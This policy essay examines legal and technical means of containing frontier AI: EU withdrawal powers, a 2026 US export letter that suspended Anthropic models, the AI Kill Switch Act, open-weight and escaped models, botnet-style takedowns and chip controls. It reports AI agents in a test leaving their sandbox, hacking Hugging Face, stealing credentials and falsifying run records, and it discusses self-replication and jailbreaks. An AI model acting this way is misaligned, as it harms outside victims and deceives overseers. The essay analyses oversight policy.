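Laws on dangerous microbes already work roughly like this. An EU directive of 2009 sorts laboratory work with genetically modified microorganisms into four classes of risk and prescribes containment measures for each. At the highest level, a laboratory must have an airlock, filters on its air supply and exhaust, and lower air pressure inside than outside, so that air leaks inwards. Work in the two highest classes needs the authority's consent in advance, and the authority has to organise inspections. (The United States is patchier. Laboratories must register and accept inspections to hold certain listed pathogens and toxins, but many of the detailed containment rules are guidance or conditions of government funding.)

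The directive covers laboratory work with modified organisms, and a separate one covers releasing them into the environment or selling them. The AI Act resembles the rules on release and sale, but the EU has no equivalent of the laboratory directive for AI. Such a law could classify tests by what the developer is doing. For example, running a hacking agent with its safeguards off might require an isolated network, an independent check of that isolation before the test, and someone on duty who must stop the run when an alarm goes off.

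The comparison with biological containment is limited because biologists usually know how dangerous a microbe is before they begin, while developers may be testing a model to find out how dangerous it is. Unlike a virus, a model can also search for weaknesses in its containment, so a software barrier that passes inspection may fail against a better model a few months later. An AI containment standard would therefore need frequent updates and inspectors who could try to break out themselves.

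Inspection does not guarantee containment in biology either. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease infected cattle near Pirbright in Surrey, where a government-licensed site was working with the virus. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through old, leaking drains. Because the site was licensed, though, the authorities knew where to look for the source.

### The White House Accord

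The United States has no comparable federal law for AI. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

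On paper, the accord's auditor provision goes further than SB 53, which does not require an auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory that drops its auditor faces bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, while a developer that fails to file a report due under SB 53 faces a civil penalty. The FTC might pursue a signatory for deceiving its customers if it falsely claimed in public to follow the accord, but the signatory could avoid that by not making the claim.

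## Can a government order an AI system shut down or forbid it to be built?

The White House Accord gives nobody the power to stop a model. But in June 2026, three and a half months before the Accord was signed, the US government took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide with a single letter. The government relied on export law, which Congress wrote for other purposes. The European Union has a power designed for stopping models, but it works more slowly.

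### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The Commission would normally go through several steps before using this power.

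| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The AI Office asks the provider for documents and information (Article 91) | The AI Office sets a deadline in its request |
| The AI Office evaluates the model itself, with access to its source code if necessary (Article 92) | No limit in the Act |
| The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises from it binding | No limit in the Act |
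| The provider comments on the planned measure | At least 10 working days, unless the matter is too urgent |

The Act calls the final decision a "request", but a provider that deliberately or negligently ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission might be able to request a withdrawal without the evaluation, because Article 93 expressly requires one only before the Commission imposes measures to reduce a systemic risk, and allows a withdrawal wherever it is "necessary and appropriate".

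Even an urgent withdrawal would probably have come too late to help Hugging Face, since the agents spent only about two and a half days inside its systems. The withdrawal power suits a model that stays dangerous for as long as it is on sale. It is poorly suited to the research model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI had never put that model on the market.

### The letter that took two models offline

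On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government before frontier models are released. Anthropic gave the government an early look at its new model and worked with officials to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The company released the model as Fable 5 for the general public and as Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, for a smaller group of customers.

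On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

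The dispute was about misuse of Fable 5, not its escape. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) that could make Fable 5 work as a cyberweapon. He also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

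On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*).

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation usually requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the Commerce Department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

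The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might help the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Because that regulation concerns particular countries, it is an odd basis for barring all foreigners.

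Both grounds assume that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A user types a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if it transferred no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring some remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

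The government has two possible replies. One, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers, is that access to a model might gradually hand over its technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States leave out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers one.

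Rozenshtein suggests instead that some individual answers are controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use a cyberweapon. That argument is more convincing, but it would justify blocking those answers, not banning all foreign use, unless Anthropic's filters did not work. He considers the government's authority plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before public access returned.

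Emergency sanctions law looks even weaker. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency, and the Treasury has used it to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of the act to control "informational materials", which might well include a model's answers. The Harvard essay also considers a 2019 executive order on threats to American communications technology, but that order was meant to keep foreign products out.

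A company that wants to keep its government contracts and avoid prosecution may obey a legally doubtful order, as Anthropic did. But these powers all concern dealings with foreigners. Lutnick's letter did not forbid Anthropic's American employees to run Mythos 5 in their own laboratory, and none of these laws clearly lets an official stop an American company's hacking test that has got out of control.

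### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to give the government power to order AI systems shut down. The sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). California's legislature passed a similar bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of models costing over $100 million to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large and expensive models whether or not they were used for anything risky.

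The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, also uses a $100 million threshold. It defines an AI system as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than that at American cloud prices. A "covered entity" is one that operates such technology, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A rich laboratory that builds powerful models but sells nothing would fall outside the bill, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security changed these definitions by regulation.

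Covered companies would have to be able to:

- stop inference, which means running the model to produce output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving its users to an earlier version.

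After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could order a company to take any of the four steps if a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
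- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Two of the bill's supporters say it lets the government act on a threat or a credible risk, but the text requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has already happened. Only the second kind of incident requires harm, so the Secretary could still act before any harm occurs.

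A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its operating records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check compliance, inspecting the company's premises if necessary. The bill sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision, but the company would have only 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. The request would not suspend the order, and it would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

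The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so it might find paying the fine cheaper than switching off its main product. But the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to sue, and defying a court order is much riskier than paying a fine.

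### Would the attack on Hugging Face have counted?

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face attack. But a covered incident under the bill must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the definition of a loss-of-control scenario repeats the phrase. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill defines it as taking place in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. The bill does not define "other structured testing".

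OpenAI could argue that the exclusion covers the whole attack. ExploitGym was clearly a structured test, and the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were trying to do well in it. The exclusion also has a sensible purpose, like the exception for evaluations in California's SB 53. If "other structured testing" had to meet every condition for red-teaming, that phrase would be redundant.

The opposing argument is that the agents left the test when they left the sandbox, because Hugging Face's servers were not a controlled environment and OpenAI was not testing anything there. Courts often read a general phrase that follows a specific one as covering only similar things, which here would mean tests in controlled environments. If the exclusion did not cover the attack, the attack would probably have counted as a loss of control. It might also have counted as concealment, because some agents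 falsified the records of their runs.

The sponsors' statement supports both sides. It says the bill addresses the problems caused by the July attack, but it refers to future incidents involving "a deployed AI model", and OpenAI never deployed the model that did most of the hacking. The version of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible, so the drafters probably wrote the exclusion without the attack in mind.

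The second reading makes more sense, because the first would exempt the tests most likely to hurt outsiders. But OpenAI could reasonably argue for the first. The Secretary could not settle the matter by regulation, because the bill lets the Secretary redefine "covered entity" and "covered technology" but not "covered incident". Congress could remove the ambiguity by excluding only what happens inside the test environment.

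Even on the second reading, the bill would not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended, and would then have had 15 days to report it. The earlier warnings are a better case for the bill. In May, agents reached the internet without permission during training runs, although training may not count as testing. If OpenAI had been required to report that as a loss of control, the Secretary would have heard by about 10 June and could have ordered a suspension a month before the attack.

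### What a shutdown control can do

A provider can stop inference by ending the program that runs the model on its servers. An agent that depends on those servers then stops too, even if it is working inside someone else's network. OpenAI could presumably have ended the July attack this way at any moment if it had known the attack was under way.

Shutting down an agent does not stop ordinary programs it has already installed elsewhere. For example, switching off Mythos 5 would not have removed its malicious package from the 15 systems that ran it. Stolen passwords also work until their owners change them, and the provider cannot shut down copies of the model on other people's machines.

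The shutdown control also has to work when agents have taken over some of the developer's own machines, as OpenAI's agents did. An operator cannot rely on a shutdown command sent through a machine that an agent controls, and needs a separate way to cut the power or the network connection. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to have a working control, but the government's technical standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary.

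Stopping a widely used system harms people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to the model the government made it withdraw. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that companies that had built Fable 5 into their software might lose service, particularly if they had set it to adopt the newest model automatically. CEPA argues that the order, which was meant to prevent cyberattacks, hurt the people who defend against them. Anthropic's older models stayed available, so many customers had an alternative. But if a hospital relied on a single model to sort emergency calls, a sudden shutdown could endanger patients more than the fault that prompted it.

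Better technical controls make narrower legal restrictions possible. Lutnick's order targeted foreign nationals but affected everyone, because Anthropic had no reliable way to separate them from its other users. If a provider can suspend one account or disable one ability, an official has less reason to order the whole system shut down.

### Who should decide, and when

The proposals for new American powers differ mainly in how bad things must get before anyone can act.

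| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | A covered incident, which need not have caused harm | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Slowing, suspending or shutting down systems run by large commercial providers |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities | Congress, in the statute itself | A permanent ban, and a pause in advanced AI development until federal regulation is in place |
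| Draft bill promoted by Anthropic, October 2026 | Imminent catastrophic harm: over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured | A federal judge | Blocking a dangerous model |
| Dario Amodei's outline, 30 November 2026 | An unacceptable risk, or abilities that have outrun safety measures | A regulator, using mandatory tests | Training, internal use and release by frontier companies |

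The government's treatment of Anthropic is a good reason to want a judge involved. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out the company in June, four months after the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein calls the export letter "standardless" and wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. Going to court need not take long, since federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency.

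The bigger problem with the October draft is its high threshold. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below it, so the government would have had to persuade a judge that the agents were about to do something much worse. Charlie Bullock of the legal research organisation LawAI criticises the draft in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, which also reports that the draft would override some state AI laws.

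Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises a plan by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that goes much further. Frontier companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began to train a new model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would then check models for hacking ability, biological risks and loss of control. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. Article 93 probably doesn't cover unreleased models like the one behind the July attack, but this plan would.

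He also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successors, with an exception for safety work. The aim is to keep people involved as AI speeds up AI development. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told TechCrunch that the waiting periods were "too fast" and that progress could still accelerate dramatically.

Bullock agrees with much of the plan but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it, because the October draft is the only federal bill the company has supported. Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities. Congress could test that promise by introducing a bill containing his proposals.

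### Banning a system by its outcome

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities.

A developer has trouble knowing in advance whether it will break a law against building AI that surpasses humans. It chooses the data, computing power and training method, but discovers many of the model's abilities only by testing it after training. By then the forbidden system exists, and if it is as dangerous as the law's sponsors fear, a penalty may come too late to prevent harm. The threshold is also hard to define, because computers have beaten the best human chess players for decades, and a model can be brilliant at mathematics but poor at planning a week's work. A court would need to know which abilities count and whether to compare the system with an average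 person, an expert or humanity as a whole.

The usual reply is that a law can ban an outcome and still be enforced through things inspectors can measure. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has invented yet, and separately lists known chemicals for inspection. A law could likewise ban superintelligence and require permission for any training run above a certain size. It could also require developers to show that a planned system would fall short of superintelligence, instead of requiring the government to prove the opposite. The temporary pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would make enforcement a little easier because officials would not have to recognise superintelligence, but they would still need a workable definition of "advanced" AI.

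This reply deals with the problem of timing fairly well, but it would also stop many projects that would never have produced anything dangerous. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Sanders answers by comparing the situation to driving toward a cliff, where the driver should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

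Amodei's plan also faces the measurement problem. He would block models whose abilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he leaves the figures to a qualified agency. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case approval cannot work because nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would carry on as before, now with official approval. If they are right, a regulator would have to refuse permission whenever it was unsure, and the two approaches would differ much less than their supporters suggest.

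### What lapses in January

Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass the AI Kill Switch Act that year. That bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act will lapse with the 119th Congress on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, but it will lapse too unless the Senate passes it by then. Amodei's outline will not lapse because it is an essay, not a bill.

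Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that they will have a better chance of passing AI legislation but that the White House will be unenthusiastic. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of the votes in each chamber.

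## What can the law do about openly published, foreign or escaped models?

A shutdown order works if whoever receives it controls the machines running the model. It fails when thousands of people have downloaded the weights, when the developer is in a country whose courts ignore the order, or when a copy is running on someone else's server. An authority then has to find someone else it can legally compel, such as a hosting company, an app store, the owner of a machine or a chip seller.

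### Published weights

Anyone who downloads the weights of an open-weight model can run it without contacting the developer again. The developer can delete its own copy and ask sites such as Hugging Face to do the same, but other people keep their copies and can make more. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Somebody soon posted them publicly, and Meta's takedown notices did not stop the weights from circulating.

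Developers also can't enforce safeguards on weights that people have already downloaded, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out. Filters on the developer's servers don't apply to downloaded copies, and users can train the model to stop refusing requests.

The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-weight models from some documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The developer of a frontier open-weight model must therefore assess and mitigate its risks, and can do so effectively only before publication. The European Commission could still order the provider to withdraw the model from the market, which would stop the provider from distributing it but would not retrieve copies already downloaded.

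The EU's code of practice also stops requiring signatories to secure a model's weights once they publish them, and it exempts any model less capable than one already available for download. The second exemption is reasonable, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it means that each better open-weight release shrinks the set of models that companies have to protect.

U.S. Representative Ted Lieu said in August that his AI Kill Switch Act would not affect open-weight models as written. He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change whatever they want once they have the weights (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He did not rule out including them in the bill's "alert system" later.

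The US House of Representatives bill may go slightly further than he suggested, because a covered company need not have developed the model itself. A big cloud company that hosted someone else's open-weight model could receive an order to switch off its own copy, if both the company and the model exceeded the bill's financial thresholds. People running the same model on their own machines could keep using it.

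How much this gap matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Estimates from 2026 range from four to eight months:

- Epoch AI, a research institute, puts the average lag since January at four months on its index of general ability.
- The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.
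- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in May, and judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*.

A model that does well on other tasks is not always as good at hacking. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, topped a major coding leaderboard, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

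OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July. If AISI's estimate holds, a downloadable model will match its hacking ability between November 2026 and February 2027. Governments therefore have a few months after a closed model shows a dangerous ability to decide what developers must do before publishing a downloadable model with similar ability.

### Developers in other countries

A statute can cover foreign companies. The AI Act, for example, applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market. But officials cannot search an office or seize a bank account in another country without that country's consent, and courts generally refuse to collect another country's fines. The Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security investigate abroad only "consistent with applicable law", so it would not remove these limits.

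An authority's practical power over a foreign company depends on what the company has or wants in the authority's territory. Clearview AI had nothing to lose in Europe and has reportedly paid none of its EU fines. A company with a local office, revenue or a large market has much more reason to obey. Apple and Google can also remove a foreign company's app from their stores, and both have offices in Europe where a regulator can serve an order. But removing an app does not close a website or delete downloaded weights, as Italy found with DeepSeek.

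A government can also bar its own agencies from using a model. On 19 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian federal agencies to remove from their systems DeepSeek's products and other companies' services that use its models. The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026) reports that the department feared the transfer of sensitive data to China. The order binds agencies and affects their suppliers, but private users can continue as before. In the state-run Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, the analyst Ma Jihua says that Washington cannot fully contain wider adoption because anyone can deploy the models independently. Global Times has an obvious interest in publishing this view, but Ma is right about the technology.

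The Trump administration considered sanctioning Chinese developers of open-weight models, putting them on a trade blacklist and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. It backed off after Silicon Valley objected. Such measures could slow a developer's next model by cutting its revenue and its access to American technology. To stop the use of a model already released, the government would have to act against its users. That would be a large undertaking because people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over a billion times, according to Mondaq.

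### Copies that the developer does not control

If an agent copies its weights to a rented server and runs there, the developer can no longer stop it by switching off its own machines. The developer also normally has no right to break into the server, even to delete its own model.

Once the owner of a server learns that a copy of the model is on it, they can disconnect the server or wipe the disk, ideally after saving the contents as evidence. If the owner is a hosting company, its terms of service will usually let it suspend a customer whose account is attacking others or paying with a stolen card. Police who learn of the copy can act with the owner's consent or with a warrant.

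To survive like this, a model would have to obtain its weights, find powerful enough machines, pay for them or steal access, and move when someone noticed. AISI reported in late 2025 that the best models succeeded at about 60% of its simplified self-replication tasks, up from about 5% in 2023, but it did not think they could yet complete the whole sequence in realistic conditions. Models have improved a lot since then. In July, OpenAI's agents stole credentials and ran their attack from a stranger's cloud application, which are two of the skills required. But as far as the published reports show, the models themselves stayed on OpenAI's servers.

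A frontier model also needs specialised servers that cost tens of dollars an hour to rent. An escaped copy cannot run on an ordinary home computer, and a hosting company will notice an unpaid bill. The danger grows as developers fit the same ability into smaller models.

The Kill Switch Act would let the government intervene before a copy of a model escapes, because its definition of a loss of control includes a model gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. At that point the developer still controls the machines and can obey an order.

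### Why victims may not hack back

A company under attack can block the attacker's connections, disconnect its own machines and ask the attacker's hosting provider to act, but it generally may not break into the attacking machine. The CFAA exempts authorised work by police and intelligence agencies but has no exception for victims. Its requirement of intentional access helps a developer whose agent escaped but would not help a victim that deliberately hacks back.

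The attacking machine often belongs to another victim, as the application on Modal did in July. If Hugging Face had broken into that application and wiped it, Hugging Face would have harmed Modal's customer and left OpenAI's servers running. Hugging Face could lawfully have asked the customer for permission to enter the application, or asked Modal to shut it down.

Supporters of hacking back argue that police are too slow. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in Congress in 2017 and again in 2019, would have let victims who first notified the FBI enter an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack, but it never passed. The argument about speed is stronger when the attacker is an AI agent, but so is the argument that victims might hit the wrong target. Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it until a week after the intrusion ended. A company would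 also probably use its own agent to hack back, and that agent could enter systems it should not.

### Court-authorised takedowns

Courts have let the authorities take measures that victims are not allowed to take themselves. The closest precedents involve botnets, which are networks of computers that a criminal has infected and controls remotely.

In 2011 a federal court in Connecticut let the FBI replace the servers that controlled the Coreflood botnet. The infected computers contacted the new servers for instructions and received a command to stop running the malicious program. In 2021 a court in Houston let the FBI delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of American email servers without telling the owners first. In 2023 the FBI, with help from foreign police, redirected the Qakbot botnet's traffic to its own servers, which sent an uninstaller to the infected machines. Over 700,000 machines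 were infected worldwide. Private companies can also go to court, as Microsoft did in 2010 when it obtained an order that cut off 277 internet domains used by the Waledac botnet.

Since 2016 a federal judge has been able to issue one warrant for damaged computers in five or more court districts, but only in an investigation of an offence under § 1030(a)(5), the CFAA's provision on damage. If nobody intended a model to escape, there may have been no such offence. Prosecutors could still tell a judge that they suspected one, or rely on a separate rule for computers whose location someone has hidden, but that rule also requires a suspected crime. Congress could resolve the doubt by letting a judge authorise the removal of an escaped model whether or not a person had committed a crime.

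An AI agent would also be a harder target than a botnet. The FBI relied on botnet programs waiting for commands and obeying them. An escaped model might take no commands from outside, so officers would need to seize or disconnect its server, and the model might already have copied itself elsewhere. But they would probably have to deal with a few large servers rather than hundreds of thousands of home computers. If any of these servers were abroad, officers would need help from the authorities there.

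### Export controls on chips

Every copy of a model needs hardware. Frontier developers train their models on many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies design, so governments can control chips more easily than files.

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 but has since relaxed some of the rules. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), moved certain exports from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. These included Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind its Blackwell chips.

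Congress may soon write the ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China into law. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. The act would block such sales for at least 18 months. Congress had not yet voted on the final package.

Smugglers have evaded the export controls on a large scale. *Chip Smuggling* (2026), a post on the personal blog A Plebe's Site, cites Epoch AI's estimate that they had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites Epoch's estimate that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it.

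The criminal cases show how smugglers move chips. In one, a Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling at least $160 million worth of chips, and members of the wider network relabelled chips with an invented brand (Park 2025, *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). In another, prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Super Micro of selling a Bangkok company servers that were really bound for China. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, the accused used a hair dryer to move stickers from real servers to dummies to fool inspectors. Engadget and Reuters value the scheme at about $2.5 billion, while GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that the accused illegally sent $510 million worth of servers to China.

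The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines collected from smugglers, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That could help, because smugglers can fool inspectors more easily than their own employees.

Export controls can delay the training of new models and limit how many copies a company can run at once, but they don't stop the owner of a finished set of weights from running it on Chinese chips or on chips it already has. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule came closest to controlling weights themselves. It required licences to export the weights of some of the most advanced closed models, but did not cover published weights. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

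### Identity checks by cloud companies

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). Such leasing was largely legal until BIS changed the rules on 19 November 2026.

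Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already installed abroad if a data centre starts using them for such a customer. Data centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

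The rule relies on identity checks. Suppliers must ask who a data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses to answer, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may also need information about their customers' customers, because the rule covers access through intermediaries. There is no good evidence yet of how companies will evade the rule, but shell companies, which smugglers already use, are an obvious way to hide who is renting.

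The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, 750 chips would do 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would take about a year to reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and over ten years to reach the 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. The rule is therefore well designed to hinder frontier training.

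It would not stop an escaped model, which might need only a server or two. The checks also look for Chinese ownership, so they would not catch an escaped model using an American company's stolen account. To find one, a cloud company would have to verify small customers as well and watch for sudden changes in how accounts are used.

### Location verification

Smuggling chips would be harder if their locations could be verified. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one method. A server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and measures how long it takes to receive a reply that cryptographically confirms the chip's identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. A chip in Johor could reply that quickly to a server in Singapore.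 From Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot reduce the delay below this minimum, so a distant chip cannot appear close unless someone has copied its secret key to a machine nearby.

No American law yet requires this. The Chip Security Act is in the same defence package as the AI Overwatch Act. A House committee passed a version 42–0 in March that did not make location tracking or remote disabling compulsory, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland says the December version would have the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia, which had opposed compulsory tracking, has announced it will require some data-centre customers outside the United States to use its tracking software.

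Location checks could show that a shipment had gone to China instead of Thailand, but not which model a chip is running or who is renting it. They are also of little use for chips that smugglers have already delivered and can keep disconnected from the verification servers.

### What treaties could add

A treaty could bind the governments that foreign developers must obey. China can order DeepSeek to test a model before publishing its weights, while an American court has little chance of enforcing such an order. A treaty could also oblige governments to help each other quickly when an escaped model runs on a server abroad. The Budapest Convention already requires its members to run a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests about computer crime, but China is not a member.

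LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* proposes that China accept a ban on using AI to speed up AI development in exchange for equal access to chips from the United States. The essay argues that China has no reason to slow its research while export controls keep it behind, since better algorithms are its best chance of catching up. It compares the proposed deal to Cold War agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted limits that left them with roughly equal nuclear arsenals. It recommends keeping the export controls until there is a deal, because they give the United States something to trade.

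The United States could not take the chips back, however, if China broke its promise. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* describes one answer, chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licence. But China would be unwise to depend on chips that Washington could switch off. After the US government cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, even President Macron of France, a US ally, warned about a country that can "turn off the switch" from one day to the next, Mondaq reports. China might accept such chips if both countries had to approve any shutdown.

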